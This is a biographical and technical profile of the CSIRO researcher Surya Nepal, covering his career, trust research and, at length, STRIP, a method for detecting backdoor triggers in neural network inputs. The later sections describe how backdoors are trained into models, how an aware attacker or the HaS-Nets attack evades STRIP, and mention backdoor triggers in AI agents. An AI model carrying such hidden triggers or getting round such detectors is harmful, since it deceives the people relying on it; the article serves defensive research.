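# Surya Nepal: career and research at CSIRO in distributed systems, cybersecurity and machine learning security

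## Education, posts and editorial roles

Surya Nepal is a computer scientist at the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. He has worked there since 2000 and leads its Cybersecurity and Quantum Systems group. Much of his research concerns the security of distributed systems, which are sets of computers, often with different owners, that work together over a network. People who use these systems depend on machines that they usually cannot inspect. He and his colleagues later studied backdoors, a related problem in machine learning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small square in an image. This work led to STRIP, a 2019 method that checks each input to a running model for such a trigger.

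CSIRO does research in agriculture, energy, health, minerals, astronomy and other fields. Its data and digital research arm, which included Nepal's group, was called Data61 for about ten years. In his 2025 keynote, *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Research at CSIRO*, Nepal described Data61 as Australia's largest organisation for data and digital research, with more than 1,000 people, including affiliates and students, and more than 200 partners in government and business. In 2026 CSIRO decided to merge Data61 with its manufacturing research unit and phase out the Data61 name.

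### Education and the first years at CSIRO

Surya Nepal's CSIRO staff profile lists a Bachelor of Engineering in computing from the National Institute of Technology in Surat, India (1993), a Master of Engineering from the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand (1996) and a PhD from RMIT University in Australia (2000). His doctoral research was on ranking images in a database, and he joined CSIRO the year he finished it.

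CSIRO's pages list Nepal's posts without years, so their order has to come partly from documents written during his career. His 2025 keynote covers the early period, starting with the Centre for Networking Technologies for the Information Economy (CeNTIE), which Terry Percival, one of the inventors of Wi-Fi, set up and led. CeNTIE began in 2001 with A$44 million, including A$14 million from the government. It rolled out a prototype national broadband network of 18 nodes, linking Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth at one gigabit per second or faster, and tested it for uses such as telehealth and surgical training in virtual reality. In 2009 CSIRO began a five-year, A$25 million research alliance with Centrelink, the agency that delivers Australia's welfare payments, and its focus was trust. Nepal said he was involved "in some capacity" in all the work he presented, so his role in either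 program is unclear.

In about 2013, Nepal was a Principal Research Scientist in the Information Engineering Laboratory of CSIRO Computational Informatics, according to TelSoc's *Surya Nepal*, an author biography that accompanies his October 2013 article on security threats in cloud computing. CSIRO had recently formed the division by merging its ICT Centre with its mathematics, informatics and statistics unit, as iTnews' *CSIRO sets up new data analytics research division* reported.

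In May 2014 the federal government announced that it would stop funding National ICT Australia (NICTA), a separate research centre for information technology, after June 2016. Takeover talks followed, and in August 2015 CSIRO and NICTA confirmed that NICTA would merge with CSIRO's Digital Productivity Flagship. The CSIRO Staff Association, the union for CSIRO's staff, gives this history in *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026). The merged body was named Data61 and led by the technology entrepreneur Adrian Turner.

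During the Data61 years, Nepal was promoted from Principal to Senior Principal Research Scientist and took on several management posts. He became leader of the Cybersecurity and Quantum Systems group. He was also mission lead for CSIRO's work on protecting critical infrastructure, such as energy and communications networks. He had presumably handed on that job by the time the group's staff page, CSIRO's *Our Staff*, was written, because the page describes it in the past tense and lists a colleague, Marthie Grobler, as leader of the critical infrastructure portfolio. He also served as theme leader and deputy research director at a body outside CSIRO.

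### The Cyber Security CRC

That body was the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre (CSCRC). In Australia's cooperative research centres, companies, government agencies and universities pool money and staff for a fixed term to work on one sector's problems. The CSCRC won $50 million over seven years from the Australian government in 2018, and its members also contributed. The members listed in CSCRC's *Who We Are* include six universities, Data61, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency), the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs, and companies such as Cisco, BAE Systems and National Australia Bank.

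The centre chose, funded and supported research projects on policy as well as technology. It also trained people and spoke publicly on security matters. With the Australian Institute of Company Directors, it wrote two editions of a set of cyber governance principles for company boards.

As deputy research director, Nepal was second to Helge Janicke, the research director and deputy chief executive. Nepal was also a theme leader, which implies that he led one strand of the research program, though CSIRO does not name it. His own group had close ties to the centre. Data61's director sat on the centre's board ex officio, and the group's website had a section on its collaboration with the centre. Kristen Moore, one of the group's team leaders, held a joint position at Data61 and the centre and worked at the centre on cyber deception, the use of decoys to mislead intruders.

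The centre no longer exists. Its chief executive, Rachael Falk, described the office being packed up at the end of the centre's term in her introduction to CSCRC's *Cyber Security Roadmap and Guidance for Cooperative Research Centres*, published in January 2025, seven years after the grant. The paper describes winding down as the normal last phase of any such centre, when managers pass on intellectual property, return or destroy data and dissolve the organisation. The company behind the centre was deregistered on 2 July 2025, according to the business records collected in *What does Cyber Security Research Centre Ltd do for the Australian Government?*. Nepal has since become a theme leader at the Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide.

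### The group and its size

CSIRO's published figures for the size of its Cybersecurity and Quantum Systems group differ, mostly because they date from different times. In the 2025 keynote, Nepal said the group had more than 60 scientists and more than 50 PhD students. The staff page lists over 50 research staff and over 50 research students, while his profile lists over 50 staff and over 40 students.

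Neither web page is dated. Both list Nepal as a Fellow of the IEEE, an honour announced in December 2024, so his entry on each was written or updated after that. The profile is probably the newer of the two, because it lists eight patents where the staff page lists six, and only the profile mentions the Adelaide centre. The entries on the staff page also seem to date from different times, since one researcher's still describes conference committees for 2022 and 2023 as current. All the figures are minimums, so "over 50" could describe a group of 60. The drop in students may be real, but the staff numbers don't show whether the group has grown or shrunk.

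CSIRO divides the group into four teams: Cyber Security Automation and Orchestration, Distributed Systems Security, Human Centric Security, and Quantum Systems. In Quantum Systems, Muhammad Usman leads more than 20 researchers working on quantum algorithms, software and security. Most of the group's senior staff work at Marsfield in Sydney or Clayton in Melbourne, and a few people work in Adelaide. Dongxi Liu, a cryptographer who worked with Nepal on some of the trust research of the 2000s, is the group's sciences lead.

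Outside money pays for a good part of the work. In his keynote, Nepal counted more than 20 externally funded projects. The largest with a stated value was a A$12.25 million program on 6G mobile network security for the Department of Home Affairs. Over his career, his funders have included the Australian Research Council, the US Army, Boeing and NATO. He also said the group ranks in the top ten worldwide for papers at the leading security conferences, but he does not name the ranking in his slides, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the claim.

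### Publications, editorial work and the IEEE Fellowship

Nepal's 2013 biography credited him with more than 100 publications and two patents. His CSIRO profile lists more than 300 publications, eight patents as co-inventor, three edited books and 21,777 citations on Google Scholar. It gives his h-index as 66, meaning that 66 of his papers have at least 66 citations each. His i10-index, the number of papers with at least ten citations, is 311. The figure of "more than 300" publications is likely out of date, because it barely allows for papers with fewer than ten citations, including recent ones that have had little time to collect any.

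Counts like these reflect a group's work as much as one person's, because someone who leads 50 researchers and supervises students for two decades will be named on many papers. Nepal opened the keynote by thanking the students and the research and engineering staff who contributed to the work he presented.

His publication venues have also changed. In 2013 the venues listed first were database and web services conferences such as VLDB, ICDE and ICWS. The current profile first lists the security conferences ACM CCS, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

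His editorial work has stayed closer to the earlier field. CSIRO lists him as interim editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing*, a journal about software that programs use over a network, where he had been an associate editor for several years. Both pages are undated, so it is uncertain whether he still holds the interim post. He was also an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* for several years. Both pages list him on the editorial boards of *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* and of the cybersecurity and privacy section of *Frontiers in Big Data*. Alongside his CSIRO job, he is an adjunct professor at UNSW Sydney and an honorary professor at Macquarie University, also in Sydney.

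The IEEE, the international professional body for electrical engineering and computing, made Nepal a Fellow in its 2025 class. IEEE Computer Society (2024) announced the class on 19 December 2024, citing him "for contributions to cybersecurity, trust and privacy in distributed systems". Candidates must already be senior members and have belonged to the IEEE for at least five years. The IEEE's board received 1,058 nominations that year and elevated 338 people. The citation seems to refer to the earlier half of Nepal's career. It does not mention machine learning security, although the same list honours Battista Biggio for the security of machine learning and Pin-Yu Chen for machine learning robustness and AI safety.

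### Job losses and the end of Data61

Data61 shrank before it ceased to exist. According to the union, its leaders told staff in March 2024 that a funding shortfall could reduce operations by up to 20 per cent, and CSIRO's executives then spent months denying any plan to cut jobs. In November 2025, hours before a Senate hearing, CSIRO acknowledged that the unit had lost 120 positions since July 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3* summarises evidence in which the union put this at roughly a fifth of Data61's workforce. A CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm the figure when the trade publication InnovationAus asked about it in April 2026.

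The details CSIRO released to the union show more attrition than dismissal. Of the 120 people who left, 59 resigned, 42 reached the end of fixed-term contracts that CSIRO did not renew, seven retired and ten were casual workers it let go. The union does not explain the other two departures. Early-career researchers were the largest category, at 28.

Data61's director, Jon Whittle, and CSIRO's head of manufacturing research both left on 14 November 2025, as Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit* reported. That month, CSIRO also announced that it would cut the equivalent of 300 to 350 full-time roles. It said it was considering cuts in four units, which did not include Data61: environment; health and biosecurity; agriculture and food; and mineral resources.

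CSIRO told staff of the merger decision in April 2026. In May, CSIRO (2026) described a combined unit called CSIRO Technology, with the Data61 branding "gradually transitioning over time". It said it was merging the units because closer alignment would strengthen the impact of both. InnovationAus reported the merger in the context of two years of "immense financial pressures", which could also have been a reason for it.

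In July 2026 the *Canberra Times* reported that staff had heard up to 140 roles could be at risk in the merger (reproduced in CSIRO Staff Association, *Job security fears flare at CSIRO*, 2026). In the article, the chief executive, Doug Hilton, said that no decision had been made about those roles but did not rule out further losses. Hilton named AI as an area where the merged unit's skills could have a profound effect.

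None of these accounts mentions Nepal's group, so it is unclear how much of this affected it. Marsfield lost 14 people and Clayton 20. Most of the group's senior staff work at those two sites, but the union breaks its figures down by site and job title, not by research group. The group employs early-career fellows, the kind of staff Data61 lost most of, so it plausibly lost some people too. The change of name has taken effect for the group's field. CSIRO's *Expert commentary* (2026), a November article in which Grobler explains a series of digital outages, is filed under Technology.

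## Research on image search and trust in distributed systems

### CHITRA and the 1999 paper

Nepal's doctorate was about ranking images. Every image resembles a given photograph to some degree, so a search for similar images returns a ranking, whereas an ordinary database query, such as one for all the employees in a department, returns an exact set. The ranking gets harder to compute when the user cares about several features at once, such as colour and texture, because the best match overall may not come first on either.

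Nepal worked on image search at RMIT with M. V. Ramakrishna, and they built a prototype called CHITRA. *A Research Prototype Image Retrieval System* (Nepal, Ramakrishna and Thom, 1998) presumably describes an early version. CHITRA organised its data in four levels and had its own "fuzzy" query language, in which an image could partly match a query. Users could search for concepts, such as mountains and sunset, as well as for images that looked like an example.

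The following year, *Query processing issues in image (multimedia) databases* (Nepal and Ramakrishna, 1999) addressed queries that combine features. Ronald Fagin of IBM had published a method for such queries in 1996. Nepal and Ramakrishna analysed its expected efficiency, then proposed their own method, which needed fewer database accesses. They tested both methods in CHITRA on 1,000 images, using colour histograms (how much of each colour is in an image) and Gabor features, which describe texture. They reported a significant improvement and a proof that their method did better than Fagin's "in all cases".

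Ramakrishna and Nepal (2022) is a fuller report on the same work, written while the two were still building CHITRA but not put online until 2022. In it they make the narrower claim that their method beats Fagin's for certain combining functions, the rules that turn an image's separate scores into one. They also cover searches that start from several example images, and propose judging such searches on the quality of the results as well as the computing resources they use.

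### The threshold algorithm

Researchers now call the method the threshold algorithm. It needs one list per feature, sorted from the best match to the worst, and it can use each list in two ways: by reading down from the top or by looking up the score of a particular image. The combining function must be monotone, which means that raising one of an image's scores never lowers its overall score. To find the best *k* images, the algorithm works as follows:

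1. Read the next entry in every list.
2. For each image that appears, look up its scores in the other lists and compute its overall score. Remember only the best *k* images so far.
3. Apply the combining function to the last score read in each list, as if they all belonged to one image. The result is the threshold.
4. Stop if *k* images have overall scores at least equal to the threshold. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

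Suppose a database holds six images, A to F, with these invented scores, and the user wants the single best match. The combining function is the minimum, so an image's overall score is the lower of its two scores.

| Position | Colour list | Texture list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0.90 | D, 0.95 |
| 2 | B, 0.60 | E, 0.90 |
| 3 | C, 0.50 | F, 0.80 |
| 4 | D, 0.40 | A, 0.70 |
| 5 | E, 0.30 | B, 0.55 |
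| 6 | F, 0.20 | C, 0.10 |

The first round finds images A and D. A has a texture score of 0.70, so its overall score is 0.70, while D's is 0.40. The threshold is 0.90, the smaller of 0.90 and 0.95, and A's score is below it. The second round finds B, with an overall score of 0.55, and E, with 0.30. The threshold drops to 0.60. A's score is now above it, so the search ends without checking C or F. Skipping them is safe because they are below position 2 in both lists, so neither can score more than 0.60 for colour or 0.90 for texture.

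Fagin's earlier method reads until *k* images have appeared in every list, and only then looks up the missing scores. In this example, it would read four rows and need 12 accesses, counting both reads and lookups. Reading both lists in full would also take 12, while the threshold algorithm needs eight.

The standard analysis of the algorithm is *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware*, by Fagin, Lotem and Naor. They write that at least three groups discovered it independently and that Nepal and Ramakrishna published it first. The other two groups were their own and that of Güntzer, Balke and Kiessling. It is less clear who discovered it first, because Lotem had already defined the algorithm in a course project at the University of Maryland in autumn 1997.

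Fagin and colleagues describe the 1999 algorithm as equivalent to theirs. However, Nepal and Ramakrishna's analysis used a weaker notion of optimality and assumed a property of the combining function that, in effect, restricts it to the minimum. Fagin and colleagues proved the algorithm correct for every monotone function, including sums and averages. In the example above, averaging would give A a score of 0.80 against a threshold of 0.75 after two rounds, so the search would end at the same point.

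Their analysis also qualifies the claim to win "in all cases". The threshold algorithm never reads further down the lists than Fagin's method, but it may make more lookups, so it can do more total work on some databases, though only by a constant factor.

The larger addition was a standard called instance optimality. An algorithm meets it if, on every single database, its cost is at most a fixed multiple of any correct competitor's cost, plus a constant. This is much stronger than a guarantee about the worst case, which would let an algorithm waste effort on easy databases. If there are $m$ lists, each read costs $c_S$ and each lookup costs $c_R$, the multiple for the threshold algorithm is at most

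$$m + m(m-1)\frac{c_R}{c_S}.$$

With two lists, and lookups that take as much work as reads, this comes to 4. If a lookup takes ten times as much work as a read, it comes to 22, a much weaker guarantee. Fagin and colleagues designed variants for systems where lookups take much more work than reads or are impossible. The result also excludes competing algorithms that make "wild guesses" by looking up an image before it has appeared in any list, since a lucky guess can beat any systematic method.

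Fagin, Lotem and Naor received the 2014 Gödel Prize, an annual award for outstanding papers in theoretical computer science, for this paper. Nepal and Ramakrishna did not share the prize, which seems reasonable because much of the paper is about instance optimality and the variants, and these went well beyond the 1999 work.

### The Trust Extension Device

At CSIRO, Nepal next studied the problem of relying on a computer or service that someone else controls. His team considered the case of a company's agent who visits a customer and needs to reach the company's server from the customer's computer. The company can give the agent a digital certificate to prove who is connecting, but the certificate normally works on only one machine. If the agent could move it to the customer's computer, malware there might steal it.

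Nepal and John Zic filed a provisional patent in September 2006 for a portable device to solve this. Zic led the project, and H. Hwang and David Moreland worked on the early design with them. CSIRO announced a prototype, the Trust Extension Device, in February 2008. In *Put trust in your pocket* (2008), Zic said the device would allow secure transactions anywhere, "even in an internet café". According to iTnews' *CSIRO develop secure two-way transaction device*, the organisation issuing the device would choose its software.

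The European patent application *A portable device for use in establishing trust* describes a USB key containing a trusted platform module, a chip that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing the private ones. When the user plugs in the device, it starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on top of the host's normal system. A program inside the virtual machine creates a new cryptographic key and sends it to the company's server with credentials from the chip. The server compares the credentials with its own copy and, if they match, returns a certificate that the two sides use to communicate securely. If the user loses the device, the company can revoke its credentials.

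The virtual machine was the weak point. The application describes it as isolated from the untrusted parts of the host, but Nepal's team later acknowledged that this kind of virtual machine could not provide proper isolation. The host's operating system runs underneath it, so malware in that system could interfere with everything running above it. The early prototype also imitated the security chip in software.

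In *Trusted Computing Platform in Your Pocket* (2010), Nepal, Zic, Dongxi Liu and Julian Jang presented a hardware version they had developed. The device had its own processor, a small version of Linux and a real security chip. It relied on the host only for power, an internet connection, and a screen and keyboard.

The team demonstrated it with a mock bank. After the customer entered a password, the bank's server sent the device a random number as a challenge. The device created a new key and sent proof of its identity to a certifying authority, a third party that could identify genuine chips. The authority returned a certificate for the key. The device then signed a record of the software it was running. The bank checked both the certificate and the record before showing the account balances, so a stolen password alone was not enough to get past the challenge.

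This extra security slowed logins to an average of 7.6 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for a password alone. The hardware was durable. The team built six prototypes, and two of them kept working through three days of random plugging and unplugging at the CeBIT Australia trade show.

The designers assumed that the host might be hostile, but that the certifying authority was honest and the bank controlled how its devices were made. The checks covered only the device, so malware on the host could still record what the customer typed or capture the balance on the screen. The demonstration ran in a web browser, which exposed it to the usual browser attacks. Because the software was checked before it was used, an attacker who compromised the device after the check might escape notice.

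### TrustStore

TrustStore dealt with the same lack of control in cloud storage, where owners cannot inspect the servers that hold their data. According to CSIRO's *TrustStore*, it grew out of three externally funded projects: a protocol for sharing data securely for Boeing, distributed storage for the film company Animal Logic, and a patient-controlled medical record for the Department of Health and Ageing. At least the first two involved businesses that wanted to share files for the length of a project with partners who were often also competitors. Film post-production had also been a target use of CeNTIE, the experimental broadband network. Nepal said the network later received another A$10 million.

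Shiping Chen, who later worked with Nepal on STRIP, was the first author of a 2007 paper on storage services for temporary collaborations, written with Nepal, Jonathan Chan, Moreland and Zic. The paper won a best paper award. Jinhui Yao led the 2010 paper that applied TrustStore to Amazon's S3 storage service, working with Chen, Nepal, David Levy and Zic. Nepal was the project's contact at CSIRO and one of its regular authors, but this record does not show which parts of the design were his.

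According to a second page titled *TrustStore*, from CSIRO, the system splits a file into blocks, encrypts each block separately and distributes them at random across several storage services, such as Amazon S3 and Microsoft Azure. To retrieve the file, it reverses these steps. It uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data, to detect changes. Separate services manage the keys and the integrity checks, so the company storing the blocks does not have the keys needed to read them. Slides by Friedrich, Wise and Sinnott (2014) show a third service, for collaboration and user profiles.

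TrustStore's designers treated the storage providers as untrusted and the key service as at least partly trusted. They also thought it unlikely that several parties would collude to tamper with a user's data. This is a reasonable assumption for companies that have little to do with one another, but the encryption would offer little protection if the key service and the storage providers cooperated, or if one attacker broke into all of them. A hash can reveal that someone has altered a block, but restoring the block requires copies on other services, which the design allows.

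The payments company VeroGuard Systems licensed TrustStore and began integrating it into what CSIRO called an "un-hackable" cloud, a stronger claim than the design supports. Nepal also helped adapt TrustStore for genetics research, working with Richard Sinnott of the University of Melbourne and others. In *TruXy*, Nepal, Yao and colleagues tested the adapted system on genetic data from people with rare disorders of sex development. The system performed about as well as a standalone tool for the same analysis.

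Splitting files in this way creates many keys, which the owner has to store. In *Portable Key Management Service for Cloud Storage* (2012), Jang-Jaccard, Manraj and Nepal proposed storing them in the Trust Extension Device. In their design, the user encrypts a file with a random key, then encrypts that key with another whose private half never leaves the device. When a device key expires, the device deletes it, and any copies of the file left in the provider's backups become unreadable.

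Jang-Jaccard and colleagues considered six threats, including malware on the user's computer, a fake key service and a storage provider that reads or copies the data. They acknowledged that nothing tied the device to its owner, so anyone who found a lost one might be able to misuse the owner's files, and that the borrowed keyboard and screen were still exposed to spying. The device took about 2.5 seconds to start, and encrypting data on it was slow. They suggested that users who needed speed could encrypt the data on the host, provided they used a protected part of it.

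### Trust in services and social networks

Customers can use cryptography to protect files from a storage provider, but they still have to choose a provider, a problem Nepal's laboratory also worked on. *TS3*, a book chapter by three of the laboratory's researchers, combined TrustStore with an algorithm for assessing reputation and a service for managing trust. The storage service it describes used both private and public clouds.

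Some of the later work on trust probably came out of CSIRO's alliance with the welfare agency Centrelink, the Human Services Delivery Research Alliance, which aimed to improve how the Australian government delivers services. In his keynote, Nepal introduced the alliance immediately before discussing trust management in services, trust in social networks and a project called Tweet Ripple, but he did not say which of these the alliance funded. He also wrote a survey of research on trust in social networks with Wanita Sherchan and Cécile Paris.

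## The move into machine learning security

Nepal's team had already studied the problem of trust in borrowed computers and cloud storage. The same problem arises when a company pays an outsider to train an image classifier, but a trained model is harder to check. Even a small neural network consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, and nobody can find a backdoor by reading them. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal it either, because the model misbehaves only when an input contains the backdoor's trigger.

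### Gao, Wang and Ranasinghe

Nepal worked on this problem with younger researchers, some of whom came from other parts of security. Yansong Gao, also known as Garrison, completed his PhD at the University of Adelaide in 2017 and joined CSIRO as a postdoctoral fellow. He was then mainly interested in hardware security, including physical unclonable functions, which identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences. He later became a research scientist at CSIRO, and by 2019 he also had a post at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. CSIRO's *Our Alumni* lists him among former staff.

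Derui Wang completed his doctorate jointly with CSIRO's Data61 and Swinburne University of Technology. CSIRO lists him as a research scientist working on neural backdoors and model robustness.

Damith Ranasinghe was at the University of Adelaide, where Gao had studied. The STRIP preprint lists him at Deakin University, but that footnote repeats Wang's entry, including Wang's email address, and the team's next paper lists him at Adelaide. Ranasinghe has continued to write with Nepal, lately on firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. CSIRO's *Dr Surya Nepal* lists two of their papers on fuzzing, which is testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. MultiFuzz (2024) is a fuzzing tool for firmware, and FirmReBugger (2026) is a benchmark for comparing such tools.

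Gao is the first author of the STRIP paper and Nepal is the last, with Chang Xu, Wang, Shiping Chen and Ranasinghe between them. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is often the senior researcher, so Nepal's role was probably closer to supervision.

### How STRIP works

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) assumed an attacker who trains the model, controls all the training data and chooses the trigger's shape, size and position. The user receives the finished model and has a small set of clean images, but has never seen the trigger. STRIP needs no access to the model's internals, because the user only submits images and reads the probability that the model gives to each class.

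The team demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits. They added a small square to 600 of 50,000 training images and labelled all 600 as the digit 7. The model trained on these images classified clean digits correctly 98.86% of the time, about as well as a normal model. It classified digits with the square as 7 in 99.86% of cases.

A trigger like this works on any image, which makes it valuable to an attacker, but STRIP uses that same property to detect it. If someone blends a clean picture of an 8 with a picture of a 5 or a 3, the model's prediction should change or become less certain. If the 8 has the square on it, the model still outputs 7, whatever the other picture is.

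STRIP checks each incoming image as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the image and blend each with a different clean image, chosen at random from the user's set.
2. Run the model on each blended image and calculate the entropy of the prediction.
3. Average the *N* entropies.
4. Flag the original image if the average is at or below a threshold.

If there are $M$ classes and the model gives class $i$ a probability of $y_i$, the entropy of the prediction for blended image $n$ is

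$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i,$$

and the score for the original image is

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n.$$

A model that splits its probability evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. One that puts 99% on one class and 1% on another has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. With ten classes, the maximum is 3.32 bits.

STRIP's formula differs slightly from the intuition behind it. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blended image, while the intuition concerns whether the model's answers differ from one blend to the next. If a clean image's blends received ten different answers, each with complete confidence, the image would score zero and STRIP would wrongly flag it. The method therefore depends on blending to make the model unsure. It usually does, so the difference rarely matters.

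The user has no triggered images to measure, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. The user calculates the entropy of each clean image, treats the results as a normal distribution and picks an acceptable false rejection rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that cuts off the lowest 1% of the distribution, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one test on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which gives

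$$0.97 - 2.33 \times 0.30 \approx 0.27.$$

The team reported 0.28, and rounding in the published mean and standard deviation can explain the difference. This procedure lets the user choose the false rejection rate in advance, but not the false acceptance rate, which depends on a trigger the user has never seen.

### Test results

The team tested STRIP on CIFAR10, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits and on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. For each combination of dataset and trigger they used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with *N* set to 100. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the results were:

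| Dataset | Trigger | Mean entropy of clean images | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues summarised this as a false acceptance rate of less than 1%. That is true of the average over the five cases, which is 0.37%. (They gave 0.46% in a comparison with other methods, apparently because they divided by four instead of five.) But they also wrote that a 1% false rejection rate "always" keeps false acceptance below 1%, and the square trigger on MNIST is an exception. Lowering its false acceptance rate to 0.75% requires a false rejection rate of 3%.

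Clean digits had low entropy, so their entropy was close to that of triggered digits. STRIP faced the same problem with the heart trigger but still caught every case, perhaps because the heart was as large as the whole image while the square covered nine pixels. The false acceptance rate may also overstate the danger, because in a further test on CIFAR10 with a shallower network, most of the triggered images that got past STRIP did not produce the answer the attacker wanted.

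Running the model on 100 extra images for every real one would be slow, but the team found that 10 were enough to separate clean and triggered images completely on the traffic signs. The original prediction took 4.63 milliseconds, and the check added 6.125 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the ten extra predictions. Running the two in sequence takes more than twice as long as an unchecked prediction, although the model can also process the blended images in parallel.

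STRIP remained effective under several changes to the trigger. With a trigger that was 90% transparent and almost invisible, the false acceptance rate was 0.10% at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. STRIP also caught every input with a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the entire image. Other researchers had reported that large triggers could evade two rival methods, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet. Putting ten separate triggers in one model made almost no difference to detection.

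In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to text and sound. For text, they replaced a fraction of the words instead of blending images. At a false rejection rate of 3%, the method missed an average of 1.1% of triggered inputs for text and 3.55% for audio. For images they reported no false rejections or false acceptances, but this time they tested only CIFAR10 and GTSRB, not MNIST, where the square trigger had produced the 1.85% false acceptance rate.

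### Known limits and evasion

The STRIP paper acknowledged that the method was not effective against triggers that work only on certain classes. An attacker might, for example, train a model so that a sticker causes errors on pictures of cats and dogs but not ships. The trigger's effect then depends on the rest of the image, so blending in another picture can disturb it. When the team tried such a backdoor on CIFAR10, clean and triggered images still had visibly different entropy distributions. A defender with some triggered examples could have used that difference, but a STRIP user has none. The team left the problem to future work and noted that Neural Cleanse and SentiNet had the same weakness.

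They also considered an attacker who knows about STRIP and trains the model to give uncertain predictions for blended images that contain the trigger. In their test, this hid the difference between clean and triggered images. But it also raised the entropy for clean images above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum for ten classes, and the values no longer followed a normal distribution. They argued that a user setting the threshold would notice this and could reject the whole model. That is a good answer to the attack they tried, but it does not rule out a subtler one.

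*HaS-Nets* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) introduced a subtler attack, designed to hide from statistical checks, which succeeded 99% of the time against STRIP. The paper also proposed a defence for people who train their own models on data from unreliable sources. After each round of training, the defence briefly retrains the model on a small trusted dataset and measures how this changes the model's error on every other training example. Only examples that look consistent with the trusted data go into the next round. The defence reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 90% to under 15% on images, text and audio. It needs a trusted dataset 2% to 15% the size of the training data, which some users will not have.

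Nepal has since co-authored other papers on attacks, including one in 2024 on the "horizontal class backdoor", another that year on stealing model designs, and one in 2025 on poisoning in federated learning, where many parties train one model together.

### Later assessments of STRIP

Researchers now use STRIP mainly as a baseline for measuring newer methods. In *SoK* (2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that STRIP and Fine-Pruning were the second and third most popular baselines. They also found that over 73% of the defences had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. When they reran a selection of defences, many that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They did not rerun STRIP, but its original tests all used images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, so it too might fail on ImageNet-1K.

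Recent comparisons suggest that STRIP still works well on the kind of trigger it was built for. Many of them report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 50%. In tests on an audio model, *STEP* (2026) reports 99.97% and 100% for STRIP on two triggers that add a fixed sound to a recording. The newer method did much better than STRIP on attacks that transform the recording. *IDEA* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that operate computer screens. An adapted version of STRIP caught 93.7% of visual patch triggers, but no more than 16.9% of any other kind.

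STRIP does worse when the model is not a simple classifier. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) covers models that locate and label several objects in one picture. STRIP's average AUROC on these models was between 0.53 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, while the paper's new method, TRACE, scored between 0.82 and 0.90.

The most revealing failure is in *Like Oil and Water* (2025), because it involves no attempt to evade STRIP. The models had been trained for group robustness, which aims to make a model work well on every subgroup in the data and not just on average. No threshold could separate triggered images from clean ones. *Like Oil and Water* attributes this to the training making models less confident in general, so that entropy is high for every image. A user who trains a model this way to make it fairer could therefore lose STRIP's protection.

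Several methods have replaced STRIP, but none has done so everywhere. *TED++* (2025) names IBD-PSC and TED as the most effective recent defences and describes STRIP as vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. *IBD-PSC* (2024) also tests whether a prediction holds under a disturbance, but it scales the model's parameters instead of altering the image. On two further model designs, its average AUROC was always above 0.93 and usually above 0.96. It needs access to the parameters, which a customer who rents a model over the internet doesn't have, whereas STRIP needs only the output probabilities.

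The newer methods also have weaknesses. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested defences on training data in which some classes were much larger than others, as is common in medicine. They included SCALE-UP, a well-known successor to STRIP that brightens an image and checks whether the prediction changes. On MNIST, it wrongly flagged 17.5% of clean images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 84.3% when it was 100 times the size. Lin and colleagues' own method adds random noise to an image and measures how far the predicted probabilities move, an approach similar to STRIP's. Other work still builds directly on STRIP, such as *SpeechGuard* (2026), which applies its entropy test to speech recognition by disturbing the sound wave.

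### PublicCheck

STRIP is for a user whose model may have been compromised from the start. Nepal's group also worked on the case where a cloud provider or an intruder alters a good model after it has been sent to the provider. The change might be a backdoor, or compression that makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. TrustStore's method of detecting a changed file by its hash does not help here, because customers never receive the model file and a dishonest provider could publish the hash of one model while running another.

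Shuo Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) proposed in *PublicCheck* to test the model through the same queries that any customer can make. The test relies on the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. A small change to the model shifts this line slightly. Most images are far from the line and keep their labels, so the test uses images very close to it. The Cyber Security CRC supported the work.

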